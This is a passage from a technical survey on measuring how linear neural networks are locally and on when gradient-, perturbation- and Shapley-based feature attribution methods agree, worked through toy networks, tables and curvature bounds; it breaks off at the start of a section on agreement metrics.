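Normalised curvature can vary a lot within a neighbourhood, and the bound depends on its largest value there. For $f$, it is 1 at $x = 0$ and 2 at $x = -0.5$, and it grows without limit towards $x = -1$, where the slope vanishes. Normalised curvature can therefore be very high where the network is nearly flat, even if the tangent gap is tiny. $R^2$ has a similar weakness, because when the output is almost constant, a negligible wiggle makes up most of its variance.

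*The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) proposes another measure that does not depend on the output's scale. It is the rate at which the logarithm of a derivative's size rises with the derivative's order, taken over the first few derivatives. Dividing the output by ten lowers all the logarithms equally, so the rate stays the same. The rate for $\sin(kx)$ is $\ln k$, so it detects fine ripples well. It measures distance from linearity less well, because the rate for $e^x$ is 0 even though that function is curved.

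### Why a zero Hessian does not make a ReLU network linear

The logits of a ReLU network are linear within each region and bend only at the boundaries between regions, where the Hessian does not exist. A Hessian computed at a randomly chosen input will therefore practically always be zero, even if the network bends sharply nearby.

One remedy is to replace ReLU with a smooth function, usually softplus:

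$$s(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1, and its second derivative peaks at $\beta/4$. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer softplus comes to ReLU. Srinivas and colleagues used $\beta = 1000$ to imitate ReLU, while Dombrowski and colleagues also trained networks with values of 10 and below. At $\beta = 1000$, 90% of the change in slope occurs within an interval of $z$ 0.006 wide, and the second derivative peaks at 250. At $\beta = 10$, the interval is 0.59 wide and the peak is 2.5. The peaks differ by a factor of 100 even though the total change in slope is 1 in both cases, so Hessian norms from networks with different values of $\beta$ are hard to compare.

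The other remedy is to keep ReLU and compare gradients a finite distance apart. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recommend this because the step $h$ sets the scale of the measurement. For a single ReLU with input $-0.05$, a step of 0.01 leaves the slope at 0, so the estimated second derivative is 0. A step of 0.1 changes the slope from 0 to 1 and gives an estimate of 10, while a step of 1 gives an estimate of 1. All three are correct for their own distances, so a finite-difference Hessian means little without its step size. For an image with 3,072 values, a standard normal vector $z$ has a length of about 55, so a step of $hz$ puts the two gradients about $55h$ apart.

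Counting the boundaries between linear regions avoids the Hessian. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) defines one such measure, the density of linear regions averaged over the data distribution. But the density of the regions, like their size, does not alone determine how much the gradient changes.

### The size and shape of the neighbourhood

For $f$, the largest tangent gap grows a hundredfold when the radius goes from 0.1 to 1. The shape of the neighbourhood also matters. A "neighbourhood of size 8/255" can mean that every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image may change by up to 8/255, which lets the image move a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74. It can also mean a ball with a Euclidean radius of 8/255, or about 0.03, which is 55 times smaller.

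In *Beyond Local Linearity*, Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026) measure at 17 distances, the largest 10,000 times the smallest, instead of choosing one neighbourhood size. They study image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. At each distance, they take steps in 2,048 random directions from the original image, average the squared change in the features, and divide by the average predicted from the gradients at that image. A ratio of 1 means the features move as far as a linear function would move them.

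They take the directions in opposite pairs to remove the part of the error that depends only on which side the step is taken. In the example, a step of 0.1 to the right changes $f$ by 0.105, which gives a ratio of 1.10, and a step of 0.1 to the left changes it by −0.095, which gives 0.90. The average of the two ratios is 1.0025.

In every trained encoder, the ratio stayed near 1 at small distances, rose to a peak and then fell. Untrained encoders had no such peak. The largest tangent gap over a ball could not show this pattern, because it cannot fall as the ball grows. The ratio measures only how far the features move, so it would still be 1 if they moved the predicted distance in the wrong direction. It can also rise because the prediction is small. In encoders trained on adversarially altered images, the peak occurred at a distance 10 to 30 times larger, mainly because the predicted squared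 change had fallen about 2,000-fold.

For each direction, *Neural Expansion* (2026) finds the greatest distance at which the tangent approximation to the last hidden layer has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the layer's true output. The cosine depends only on the angle between the two vectors, so this measure ignores errors in length. In a trained MNIST network, the distance was 1.2 along the least sensitive directions and 0.4 along the most sensitive ones. Part of this difference may arise because the test compares whole outputs rather than changes in them. Along a direction in which the output barely moves, the tangent approximation and the true output both stay close to their starting value, so their cosine similarity stays high.

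Random directions can also miss the most important curvature. In the CIFAR-10 classifier of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, the direction of greatest curvature had an average cosine of 0.43 with the gradient of the loss, compared with about 0.02 between two random directions. Curvature is therefore much greater along the gradient than along a typical random direction.

### Following the data or leaving it

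Most random steps lead to inputs that would never occur. In the electricity data, a random step might raise the price in New South Wales and lower it in Victoria, although the two normally move together. On a plane through three data points, the points between those three can also be unrealistic. For example, the midpoint of a row from midnight and a row from noon has a time of 6 a.m. and a demand halfway between theirs, a combination that may not occur on any real morning. Training constrains a network mainly where there are data, so the network can be highly nonlinear elsewhere.

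LeJeune, Balestriero and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Rugosity Regularization via Data Augmentation*, restrict the measurement to realistic steps, such as shifting a photograph by a pixel or two, which leaves it plausible. They assume that the data lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space, and define rugosity, or roughness, as the average size of the Hessian along that surface. For ReLU networks, they use differences between the gradients of nearby regions.

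Measured linearity also depends on which inputs are used. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, LeJeune and colleagues found a squared rugosity of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ at the training images and 0.10 at the test images. The network was almost exactly linear around the images it had trained on, but not around new ones. Their residual networks had no such gap. Only the measurement on test images is informative for explanations of new predictions.

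*Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model* (2025) measures how much the matrix of first derivatives varies across real data samples in models that predict brain responses. It takes no artificial steps away from the data, but it measures linearity over the whole dataset rather than within a neighbourhood. A network could be nearly linear around every input and still have very different gradients at inputs that are far apart.

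When studying explanations, the neighbourhood should match the one that the explanation method uses, even if it includes unrealistic points away from the data. For example, a method that compares an input with a baseline of all zeros depends on the network's behaviour between the two.

### Logits, probabilities and the loss

Logits seem the natural output to measure, because softmax adds curvature of its own. But the predictions do not determine the logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that one can add any function $g(x)$ to every logit without changing a single probability:

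$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The gradient of every logit, however, changes by $\nabla g(x)$. Suppose the electricity classifier has an UP logit of $3d$ and a DOWN logit of $d$, where $d$ is the demand. Adding $4d^2$ to each of these linear logits makes both curved, and at $d = 0.5$ the slope of the UP logit rises from 3 to 7. The probability of UP at that point stays at 73%. Two networks that make identical predictions can therefore differ in how linear their logits are.

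For this reason, Srinivas and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss, which depends only on the probabilities, but this brings back the curvature of softmax. With two classes, let $m$ be the correct class's logit minus the other logit, and let $p$ be the probability of the correct class. If $m$ is exactly linear, the loss has a gradient of size $(1-p)\|\nabla m\|$ and a Hessian norm of $p(1-p)\|\nabla m\|^2$. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, its normalised curvature is $p\|\nabla m\|$, which is above zero and grows with the scale of the logits. Normalising removes the effect of rescaling the loss, but not of rescaling the logits inside it. For a ReLU network, the Hessian of the loss at an input consists entirely of this softmax term, so it contains no information about the network's creases.

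In the same paper's standard network, the gradient and Hessian norms of the loss differed more than tenfold between training and test images, but normalised curvature differed by only 2.5%. The formulas may also explain this difference, because both norms contain the factor $1-p$. This factor is tiny for training images that the network classifies with near certainty, but it cancels when one norm is divided by the other.

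Using the difference between two logits avoids both problems, because any function added to every logit cancels and the softmax's curvature doesn't affect the difference. In the electricity example, the UP logit minus the DOWN logit is $2d$ in both versions of the classifier. With more than two classes, the result may depend on which class is chosen for comparison.

### The measures side by side

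| Measure | What it compares | Same if the output shrinks tenfold? | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest tangent gap | Output and tangent, at the worst step found | No | Worse steps that the search missed |
| Hessian norm | Gradients an infinitesimal distance apart | No | Everything beyond the input, including ReLU creases |
| Normalised curvature | Hessian norm and gradient norm | Yes | As for the Hessian norm; very large where the gradient is near zero |
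| Finite-difference Hessian, rugosity | Gradients a chosen distance apart | No | Bends much smaller than the step |
| Mean absolute error of the best linear fit, including on planes | Output and fitted linear function | No | Gradient changes that barely move the output |
| $R^2$ of the best linear fit | The same, relative to the output's variance | Yes | As for the mean absolute error; low for nearly constant outputs |
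| Ratio of actual to predicted change | Size of the change in the features | Yes | Changes in the wrong direction |

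## How attribution methods compute their scores, and when they must coincide

How much linearity helps attribution methods to agree depends on where each one evaluates the network. The two-neuron network with four linear regions is small enough to work out the scores by hand:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

At the input $x = (1, 0.5)$, the output is 1.5 and the gradient is (2, 1). The baseline $b$, which represents absent features, is initially (0, 0), where the output is 0.

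### Gradient and gradient × input

The plain gradient gives feature $i$ the score $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at the input, so the scores here are 2 and 1. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. With a baseline other than zero, it becomes gradient × (input − baseline):

$$\phi_i = (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

For the baseline (0, 0), this gives (2, 0.5). Each score is how much the output would fall if the feature returned to its baseline value and the slope stayed the same as at $x$, even though the baseline may be far away. In the example, the scores add up to 2.5, but the output falls by only 1.5 because the first neuron switches off on the way to the baseline.

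The multiplication also gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline value. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a classifier that recognises a black ball on a white background. If black pixels have the value 0, gradient × input can never highlight the ball.

Both methods miss features whose effect has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the only feature gets a score of 0, even though changing it from the baseline $x = 0$ to $x = 2$ raises the output from 0 to 1.

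### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues found that the gradient of an image classifier can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical. They added a tiny amount of noise to a photograph and followed the derivatives for a single pixel along the line from the original to the noisy version. The derivatives changed considerably, although the network classified every image on the line correctly. SmoothGrad averages over such fluctuations by adding fresh random noise to the input $n$ times and taking the mean of the gradients:

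$$\phi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \xi_k), \qquad \xi_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Judged by eye, a noise level $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and the pictures changed little with more than 50 samples.

In the two-neuron network with $\sigma = 0.2$, about 4% of the noisy inputs fall in regions where the second neuron is active, and the average gradient is (1.96, 1.04). With $\sigma = 0.5$, the share is 24% and the average gradient is (1.58, 1.15).

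Noise of size $\sigma$ in each of $d$ features moves the input by about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so even modest noise moves it far when there are many features. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels scaled from 0 to 1, noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ moves the input by about 2.8. This is thousands of times the median radius of the linear regions in Lee and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network, so SmoothGrad averages gradients at points far outside the input's linear region.

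### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies each entry of the average by the change in its feature:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. The exact scores add up to $f(x) - f(b)$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus. This property is called completeness.

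In the example, the line consists of the points $(\alpha, 0.5\alpha)$. The first neuron switches on at $\alpha = 0.4$, and the second is never active. The gradient is therefore (0, 0) for 40% of the line and (2, 1) for the other 60%, which averages to (1.2, 0.6). Multiplying by the feature changes of 1 and 0.5 gives scores of (1.2, 0.3), which add up to 1.5, the full change in the output.

DeepLIFT, another baseline method, avoids evaluating the whole line. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show that DeepLIFT's standard version is ordinary backpropagation, except that it replaces each activation function's slope at the input with the average slope between the neuron's baseline value and its value at the input. In the example, the first neuron's $z$ rises from −1 to 1.5 while its output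 rises from 0 to 1.5, so the average slope is 0.6. This again gives (1.2, 0.3). The two methods can differ in deeper networks, but Ancona and colleagues found them very similar except in networks that multiply features together.

### Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

Other methods need no gradients. They replace features with their baseline values and observe the output. The simplest, which replaced one electricity feature at a time with zero, is called occlusion:

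$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } b_i)$$

The output of the two-neuron network is 0.5 at (0, 0.5) and 1 at (1, 0), so occlusion gives (1.0, 0.5).

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, replaces many features at once. A list $z$ of ones and zeros records which features keep their values and which take the baseline's, and $h(z)$ is the resulting input. For text, a zero deletes a word, and for images it greys out a patch. LIME then fits a linear surrogate, $g(z) = c + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, by minimising

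$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(h(z)) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,\,h(z))^2/\nu^2}$$

where $D$ is a distance, $\nu$ sets how quickly the weights $\pi$ fall with distance, and $\Omega$ keeps the surrogate simple, for example by limiting the number of features it uses. The surrogate's coefficients are the scores. LIME is "local" only in the sense that distant samples get less weight. Many samples lack a large share of the features.

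For the two-neuron network, there are four combinations:

| Features kept | Input to the network | Output |
|---|---|---|
| both | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| first only | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| second only | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 |

A surrogate with coefficients 1.0 and 0.5 fits all four outputs exactly, so LIME without the penalty $\Omega$ returns these scores for any positive weights. The network equals $x_1 + x_2$ at these four points, although its slope in $x_1$ at the input is 2. A surrogate can therefore fit every sampled point exactly even if the network is nonlinear between them.

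Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. Start from the baseline, switch the features to their input values one by one, and credit each feature with the change in output when it switches. The Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of features that switched before feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ have their input values. In the example, the first feature adds 1.0 and the second adds 0.5 in either order, so the Shapley values are also (1.0, 0.5).

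*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls this single-baseline version Baseline Shapley. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the popular SHAP method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP defines $v(S)$ as the expected output given the values of the features in $S$. This expectation is hard to compute, so they approximate it by averaging over the data for the absent features or by setting those features to their means.

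Exact Shapley values need the output for every combination of features, which means 128 evaluations for the seven electricity features and an impossible number for an image. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead samples combinations and fits LIME's surrogate without a penalty, weighting a combination with $k$ features present by

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

With all combinations of features included, this regression provably returns the exact Shapley values. The weight is infinite when all features are present or all are absent, so the surrogate has to match the network at both the input and the baseline.

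### Moving the baseline into the same linear region

In the example, the methods that use a baseline produce three different sets of scores. They agree if the baseline is moved to (0.9, 0.4), where the activation pattern is the same as at the input and the output is 1.2. Each feature then differs from its baseline value by 0.1, so gradient × (input − baseline) gives (0.2, 0.1). Integrated gradients gives the same scores because the gradient is (2, 1) along the whole line from the baseline to the input. The outputs at (0.9, 0.5) and (1, 0.4) are 1.3 and 1.4, so occlusion also gives (0.2, 0.1), as do unpenalised LIME and Shapley values.

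| Method | Where it evaluates the network | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (0.9, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | At the input | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.2$ | In a cloud around the input | (1.96, 1.04) | (1.96, 1.04) |
| Gradient × (input − baseline) | At the input | (2, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| Integrated gradients | On the line from the baseline | (1.2, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| Occlusion | At the input, and with each feature replaced | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.1) |
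| LIME without penalty | At combinations of input and baseline | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| Shapley values | At all combinations of input and baseline | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.1) |

Both columns use the same network, with the same linear region around the input. The five baseline methods agree in the second column because all the points they use lie in that region. None of these points is farther from the input than the baseline, so the methods must agree whenever the baseline's distance from the input is less than the region's radius. In the second column, that distance is 0.14 and the radius is 0.35.

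This guarantee is almost useless for real networks. In the MNIST network of Lee and colleagues, the baseline would have to be nearly identical to the input image, so it could not serve its purpose of representing absent features. If these methods agree on a real network with an ordinary baseline, the network must be close to linear across many regions or have some other structure that makes them agree.

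### Why the methods coincide on a linear model

Suppose that $f(x) = w\cdot x + c$ everywhere. All five baseline methods then give feature $i$ the score $w_i(x_i - b_i)$:

- **Gradient × (input − baseline):** the derivative is $w_i$.
- **Integrated gradients:** the derivative is $w_i$ along the whole line, so its average is also $w_i$.
- **Occlusion:** replacing $x_i$ with $b_i$ leaves all other terms unchanged, so the output falls by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$.
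- **Shapley values:** switching feature $i$ changes the output by this same amount whichever features switched before it, so every order gives the same credit.
- **LIME without penalty:** the output is $f(b) + \sum_i w_i(x_i-b_i)z_i$, which is already linear in $z$. The surrogate fits it with no error, provided the samples include enough different combinations.

Ancona and colleagues proved this for gradient × input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, another method that modifies backpropagation. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, give a more general argument that does not depend on how a method computes its scores. It requires three properties:

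- The scores add up to $f(x) - f(b)$.
- A feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero.
- The scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the scores for each model.

For a model that consists only of the term $w_i x_i$, the second property gives every other feature a score of zero. The first property then gives feature $i$ the whole change in output, $w_i(x_i-b_i)$. The third extends this result to any sum of such terms, so all methods with these properties give the same scores on a linear model.

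Ancona and colleagues also found a network that was nearly linear in practice. They trained two networks to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and both were 87.3% accurate. In the simpler one, which had a single hidden layer, all the methods gave practically equivalent scores, which predicted the effect of deleting almost any number of words together. In the other, a recurrent network whose gates multiply features, DeepLIFT diverged from integrated gradients. Equally accurate networks can therefore differ greatly in how well the methods agree, although these two differed in their whole architecture, not only in linearity.

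### What the equivalence leaves out

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad return the coefficients $w_i$ on a linear model, without the factor $x_i - b_i$. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of the total value of two investments after ten years:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

Someone invests \$100,000 in a fund that turns each dollar into \$1.05 and \$1,000 in another that turns each dollar into \$10. The gradient is the final value of each dollar invested, so it ranks the second investment higher. Gradient × input ranks the first higher, because it contributes \$105,000 of the final value and the second only \$10,000. The rankings differ even though the final value is linear in both amounts, because the gradient measures how much another dollar would add and gradient × input measures how much each investment contributed to the total.

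The methods must also use the same baseline for their scores to coincide. Lundberg and Lee show that, if the features are independent, SHAP gives feature $i$ of a linear model the score $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, so its baseline is the average of the data. If the average investor puts \$100,000 in the first investment and \$500 in the second, SHAP gives scores of 0 and 5,000. The second investment therefore ranks first, although it ranks second with a zero baseline.

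All methods must also explain the same output. The original definitions of LIME and integrated gradients use the probability of a class, which is nonlinear in the input even if the logits are linear.

The usual version of LIME for tables of numbers departs further from the formula above. It divides each feature's range into bins and sets $z_i$ to 1 when a sample falls in the same bin as the input. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, the coefficients are roughly proportional to the partial derivatives. However, LIME's settings affect the size of the coefficients in a complicated way, and the paper advises against reading much into their values.

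*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows how severe this can be on an exactly linear model with ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10. Changing from four bins to five pushed every coefficient close to zero. This can happen because each coefficient compares the input's bin with the other bins. With five bins, a feature value near 0 falls in the middle bin, from −2 to 2. The feature averages 0 both in this bin and across the other four, so its coefficient is close to zero. With four bins, a value of 1 falls in the bin from 0 to 5, where the average is 2.5, compared with about −0.8 across the other three.

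### Agreement without linearity

Linearity guarantees that the baseline methods agree, but they can also agree on a nonlinear function. The invented electricity logit, $4d^2 - 3t$, is nonlinear in $d$. At $d = 0.5$, $t = 0.4$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all give demand a score of 1.0 and the transfer a score of −1.2. They agree because each feature has its own term, so its effect does not depend on the other feature. Only gradient × input differs, giving demand a score of 2.0.

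Ancona and colleagues argue that the scores of all their methods can predict the effect of removing any set of features only if the model is linear. Their proof assumes that every nonlinear model has two features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, but the electricity logit is nonlinear and has no such pair.

A quadratic function shows which kinds of curvature separate the methods. With a zero baseline, consider

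$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \tfrac12\sum_i H_{ii}x_i^2 + \sum_{i<j}H_{ij}x_ix_j$$

Every method gives feature $i$ the linear part, $w_ix_i$, but they treat the other terms differently:

| Method | Share of $\tfrac12 H_{ii}x_i^2$ that goes to feature $i$ | Share of $H_{ij}x_ix_j$ that goes to feature $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 200% | 100% |
| Occlusion | 100% | 100% |
| Integrated gradients | 100% | 50% |
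| Shapley values | 100% | 50% |

Gradient × input counts the squared term in a single feature twice. Gradient × input and occlusion both credit each feature with the full pairwise interaction, while integrated gradients and Shapley values split it equally. Integrated gradients and Shapley values differ only on terms above second order. For $x_1^2x_2$, integrated gradients assign two thirds to the first feature and Shapley values assign half. Low curvature of any kind therefore brings gradient × input closer to the other three methods, whose agreement with one another depends only on the interactions.

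Some networks are strongly nonlinear but linear along the line that a method uses. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) shows that, in a ReLU network without constant terms, integrated gradients from a zero baseline equal gradient × input. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies every neuron's $z$ by the same number, so no neuron turns on or off along the line from zero to the input. If we drop the −1 from the two-neuron network, both methods give (2, 0.5). Occlusion gives (1.5, 0.5) and Shapley values give (1.75, 0.75), because they use points off that line.

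Integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion can all give different scores for the same input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients give the first feature all the credit, (1, 0), because it is the smaller one along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5), because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed from 0 to their input values. Occlusion gives (1, 1), because setting either feature to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0.

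### How far curvature can separate the scores

For a smooth network, a limit on the Hessian also limits the disagreement. Subtracting gradient × (input − baseline) from integrated gradients gives, for feature $i$,

$$(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big) - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\right]d\alpha$$

The point at $\alpha$ is at a distance of $(1-\alpha)\|x-b\|$ from the input. If the spectral norm of the Hessian is at most $H$ everywhere on the line, the gradient at that point differs from the gradient at the input by at most $H(1-\alpha)\|x-b\|$. No single entry can differ by more than that. Since the integral of $1-\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is one half, the two scores differ by at most

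$$\tfrac12\,H\,|x_i-b_i|\,\|x-b\|$$

For the electricity logit, $H$ is 8 and the input is 0.64 from the zero baseline. The bound for demand is 1.28, and the actual difference is 1.0.

The same reasoning applies to other pairs of methods, with $H$ measured over all the points where the methods evaluate the network. Occlusion changes only feature $i$, so its score differs from gradient × (input − baseline) by at most $\tfrac12H(x_i-b_i)^2$. The difference between SmoothGrad and the gradient has length at most $H\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Each bound grows with both curvature and distance, so a method that uses more distant points needs much lower curvature for the same guarantee.

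Whether the disagreement changes rankings depends on its size relative to the scores. The average gradient on the line differs from the gradient at the input by at most $\tfrac12H\|x-b\|$. Dividing this by the gradient's length gives $\tfrac12C\|x-b\|$, where $C$ is a form of normalised curvature. If $C$ were 70, as for the loss of Srinivas and colleagues' low-curvature image classifier, the difference could be as large as the gradient with a baseline only 0.03 from the input. The real disagreement may be far smaller, because the bound uses the worst direction at every point, but low curvature at the input does not by itself guarantee that the scores agree when the baseline is distant.

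Taimeskhanov and Garreau derive a broader bound for any method with their three properties. If all features lie between 0 and 1, the scores are within a distance of $\tfrac12LdM$ from gradient × (input − baseline). $M$ is the largest spectral norm of the Hessian anywhere in that range, and $L$ limits how much the scores can change when the model's outputs change slightly. Shapley values with a single baseline have such a limit because they are averages of differences between outputs.

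Integrated gradients, however, can stay large even when the function is close to zero everywhere. The function $\varepsilon\sin((x_1-x_2)/\varepsilon)$ never exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, but with a zero baseline its integrated gradients at (1, 1) are 1 and −1, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Taimeskhanov and Garreau present their theorem as covering methods of this kind, but it does not apply to integrated gradients, so the direct derivation above is necessary.

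ReLU networks have no useful Hessian. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, link the integrated gradients of a ReLU network to those of its softplus approximations. But the closer softplus comes to ReLU, the larger its peak curvature, so the bound becomes useless even as the scores settle down. An exact formula is more helpful. Suppose that the line from the baseline crosses region boundaries at the fractions $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots$, and that the gradient jumps by $J_k$ at the $k$-th crossing. Gradient × (input − baseline) then exceeds integrated gradients by

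$$(x_i-b_i)\sum_k \alpha_k J_{k,i}$$

In the two-neuron network with the baseline (0, 0), the only crossing is at $\alpha = 0.4$, with a jump of (2, 1). The formula gives differences of 0.8 and 0.2, which match the scores above. Jumps count for more the closer they are to the input, from almost nothing near the baseline to almost their full size near the input.

### One framework for eight methods

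Han and colleagues describe the methods as solutions to a single problem. Choose a random perturbation $\xi$ that turns the input $x$ into a nearby point $x_\xi$, and a loss $\ell$ that measures how badly a simple model $g$ matches the network at that point. The explanation is the simple model with the lowest average loss:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

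For all eight methods, $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of linear models and the scores are the coefficients of $g^*$. The methods differ in the perturbation and the loss:

| Method | Perturbation | Loss compares |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise, shrinking to zero | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Gradient × input | All features × a common factor close to 1 | Gradients |
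| Integrated gradients | All features × a common factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | Features set to zero at random, with more weight near the input | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Features set to zero at random, with the Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature set to zero | Falls in output |

SmoothGrad, for example, chooses the $w$ that minimises the average of $\|\nabla f(x+\xi) - w\|^2$ over the noise $\xi$. The mean minimises an average squared distance, so $w$ is the average of $\nabla f(x+\xi)$, which is the SmoothGrad formula.

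C-LIME is a version of LIME that perturbs inputs with Gaussian noise instead of removing features. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proved that it has the same expected result as SmoothGrad, even on a nonlinear network. With one feature and noise $\xi$ of variance $\sigma^2$, the least-squares slope is $\mathbb{E}[f(x+\xi)\,\xi]/\sigma^2$. The Gaussian density $p$ satisfies $p'(\xi) = -\xi\,p(\xi)/\sigma^2$, so integration by parts turns this slope into $\mathbb{E}[f'(x+\xi)]$, the average gradient that SmoothGrad estimates. The methods agree because they sample the same neighbourhood, even though C-LIME uses only outputs and SmoothGrad uses only gradients. With a finite number of samples, their results still differ by chance.

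The framework also shows why some methods return coefficients and others return coefficients multiplied by feature values. For integrated gradients and the methods that remove features, the simple model takes the perturbation $\xi$ as its input, for instance whether a feature is present, so its coefficients already include the feature values. Han and colleagues show that if the simple model took the perturbed features $x_\xi$ instead, gradient × input would become the plain gradient, and integrated gradients would no longer multiply by the input. This would remove the conflict in the investment example, but the scores would no longer give each feature's contribution, which some people want to know.

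DeepLIFT does not fit the framework, because it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood unless the network is as simple as the explanation. Each simple model $g$ has a largest loss over all allowed inputs, and $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ is the smallest such loss that any $g$ achieves. They show that however accurate an explanation $g^*$ is in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood of $x$ where its largest loss is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$.

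To prove this, let $x_{\text{adv}}$ be the input at which $g^*$ has its largest loss. That loss is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$, because no simple model has a smaller worst-case loss. Let the new neighbourhood be the line segment from $x$ to $x_{\text{adv}}$. It contains $x_{\text{adv}}$, so the largest loss of $g^*$ there is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$.

Of all lines approximating $x + \tfrac12x^2$ between −1 and 1, $x + \tfrac14$ has the smallest maximum absolute error, 0.25. The tangent at 0, which is the line $x$, is almost exact for small steps from 0, but its error grows to 0.5 at $x = 1$.

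The theorem is quite weak, because the bad neighbourhood may extend far beyond anything an explanation method uses. It does not show that two actual methods will disagree, or by how much. If the allowed inputs all lie in a single linear region, $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ is zero and one explanation can be perfect for all of them.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that when methods use different baselines, paths or perturbations, a disagreement between them reflects those choices and not the model. This is right for baselines, which can reverse a ranking even on a linear model, but too strong for paths and perturbations. Integrated gradients and occlusion with the same baseline must agree on a linear model, so if they disagree, the network must be nonlinear somewhere between the input and the baseline.

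Han and colleagues tested their theory on small networks that predicted life expectancy from 20 features of a country, such as health spending. They explained 100 predictions with seven of the methods. The gradient and SmoothGrad gave scores similar to each other, as did the five methods that return products. This fits the theory, but the task may have made agreement easy. The network in the main comparison had only 16% less squared error on test data than a linear regression, so it may have been nearly linear.

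They also perturbed the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed, with a smaller change counting as better. Each group of methods did best when the test's perturbations resembled its own: the five product methods when the features were set to zero, and the gradient and SmoothGrad when Gaussian noise was added to them.

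## Measuring agreement, and the causes of disagreement that linearity does not remove

To test whether linearity makes attribution methods agree, researchers need a measure of how similar two attributions are. Several measures exist, and the same pair can be similar by one measure and dissimilar by another. Some disagreement also remains when the model is exactly linear, so the test has to separate it from disagreement caused by curvature.

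### Six metrics and one pair of attributions

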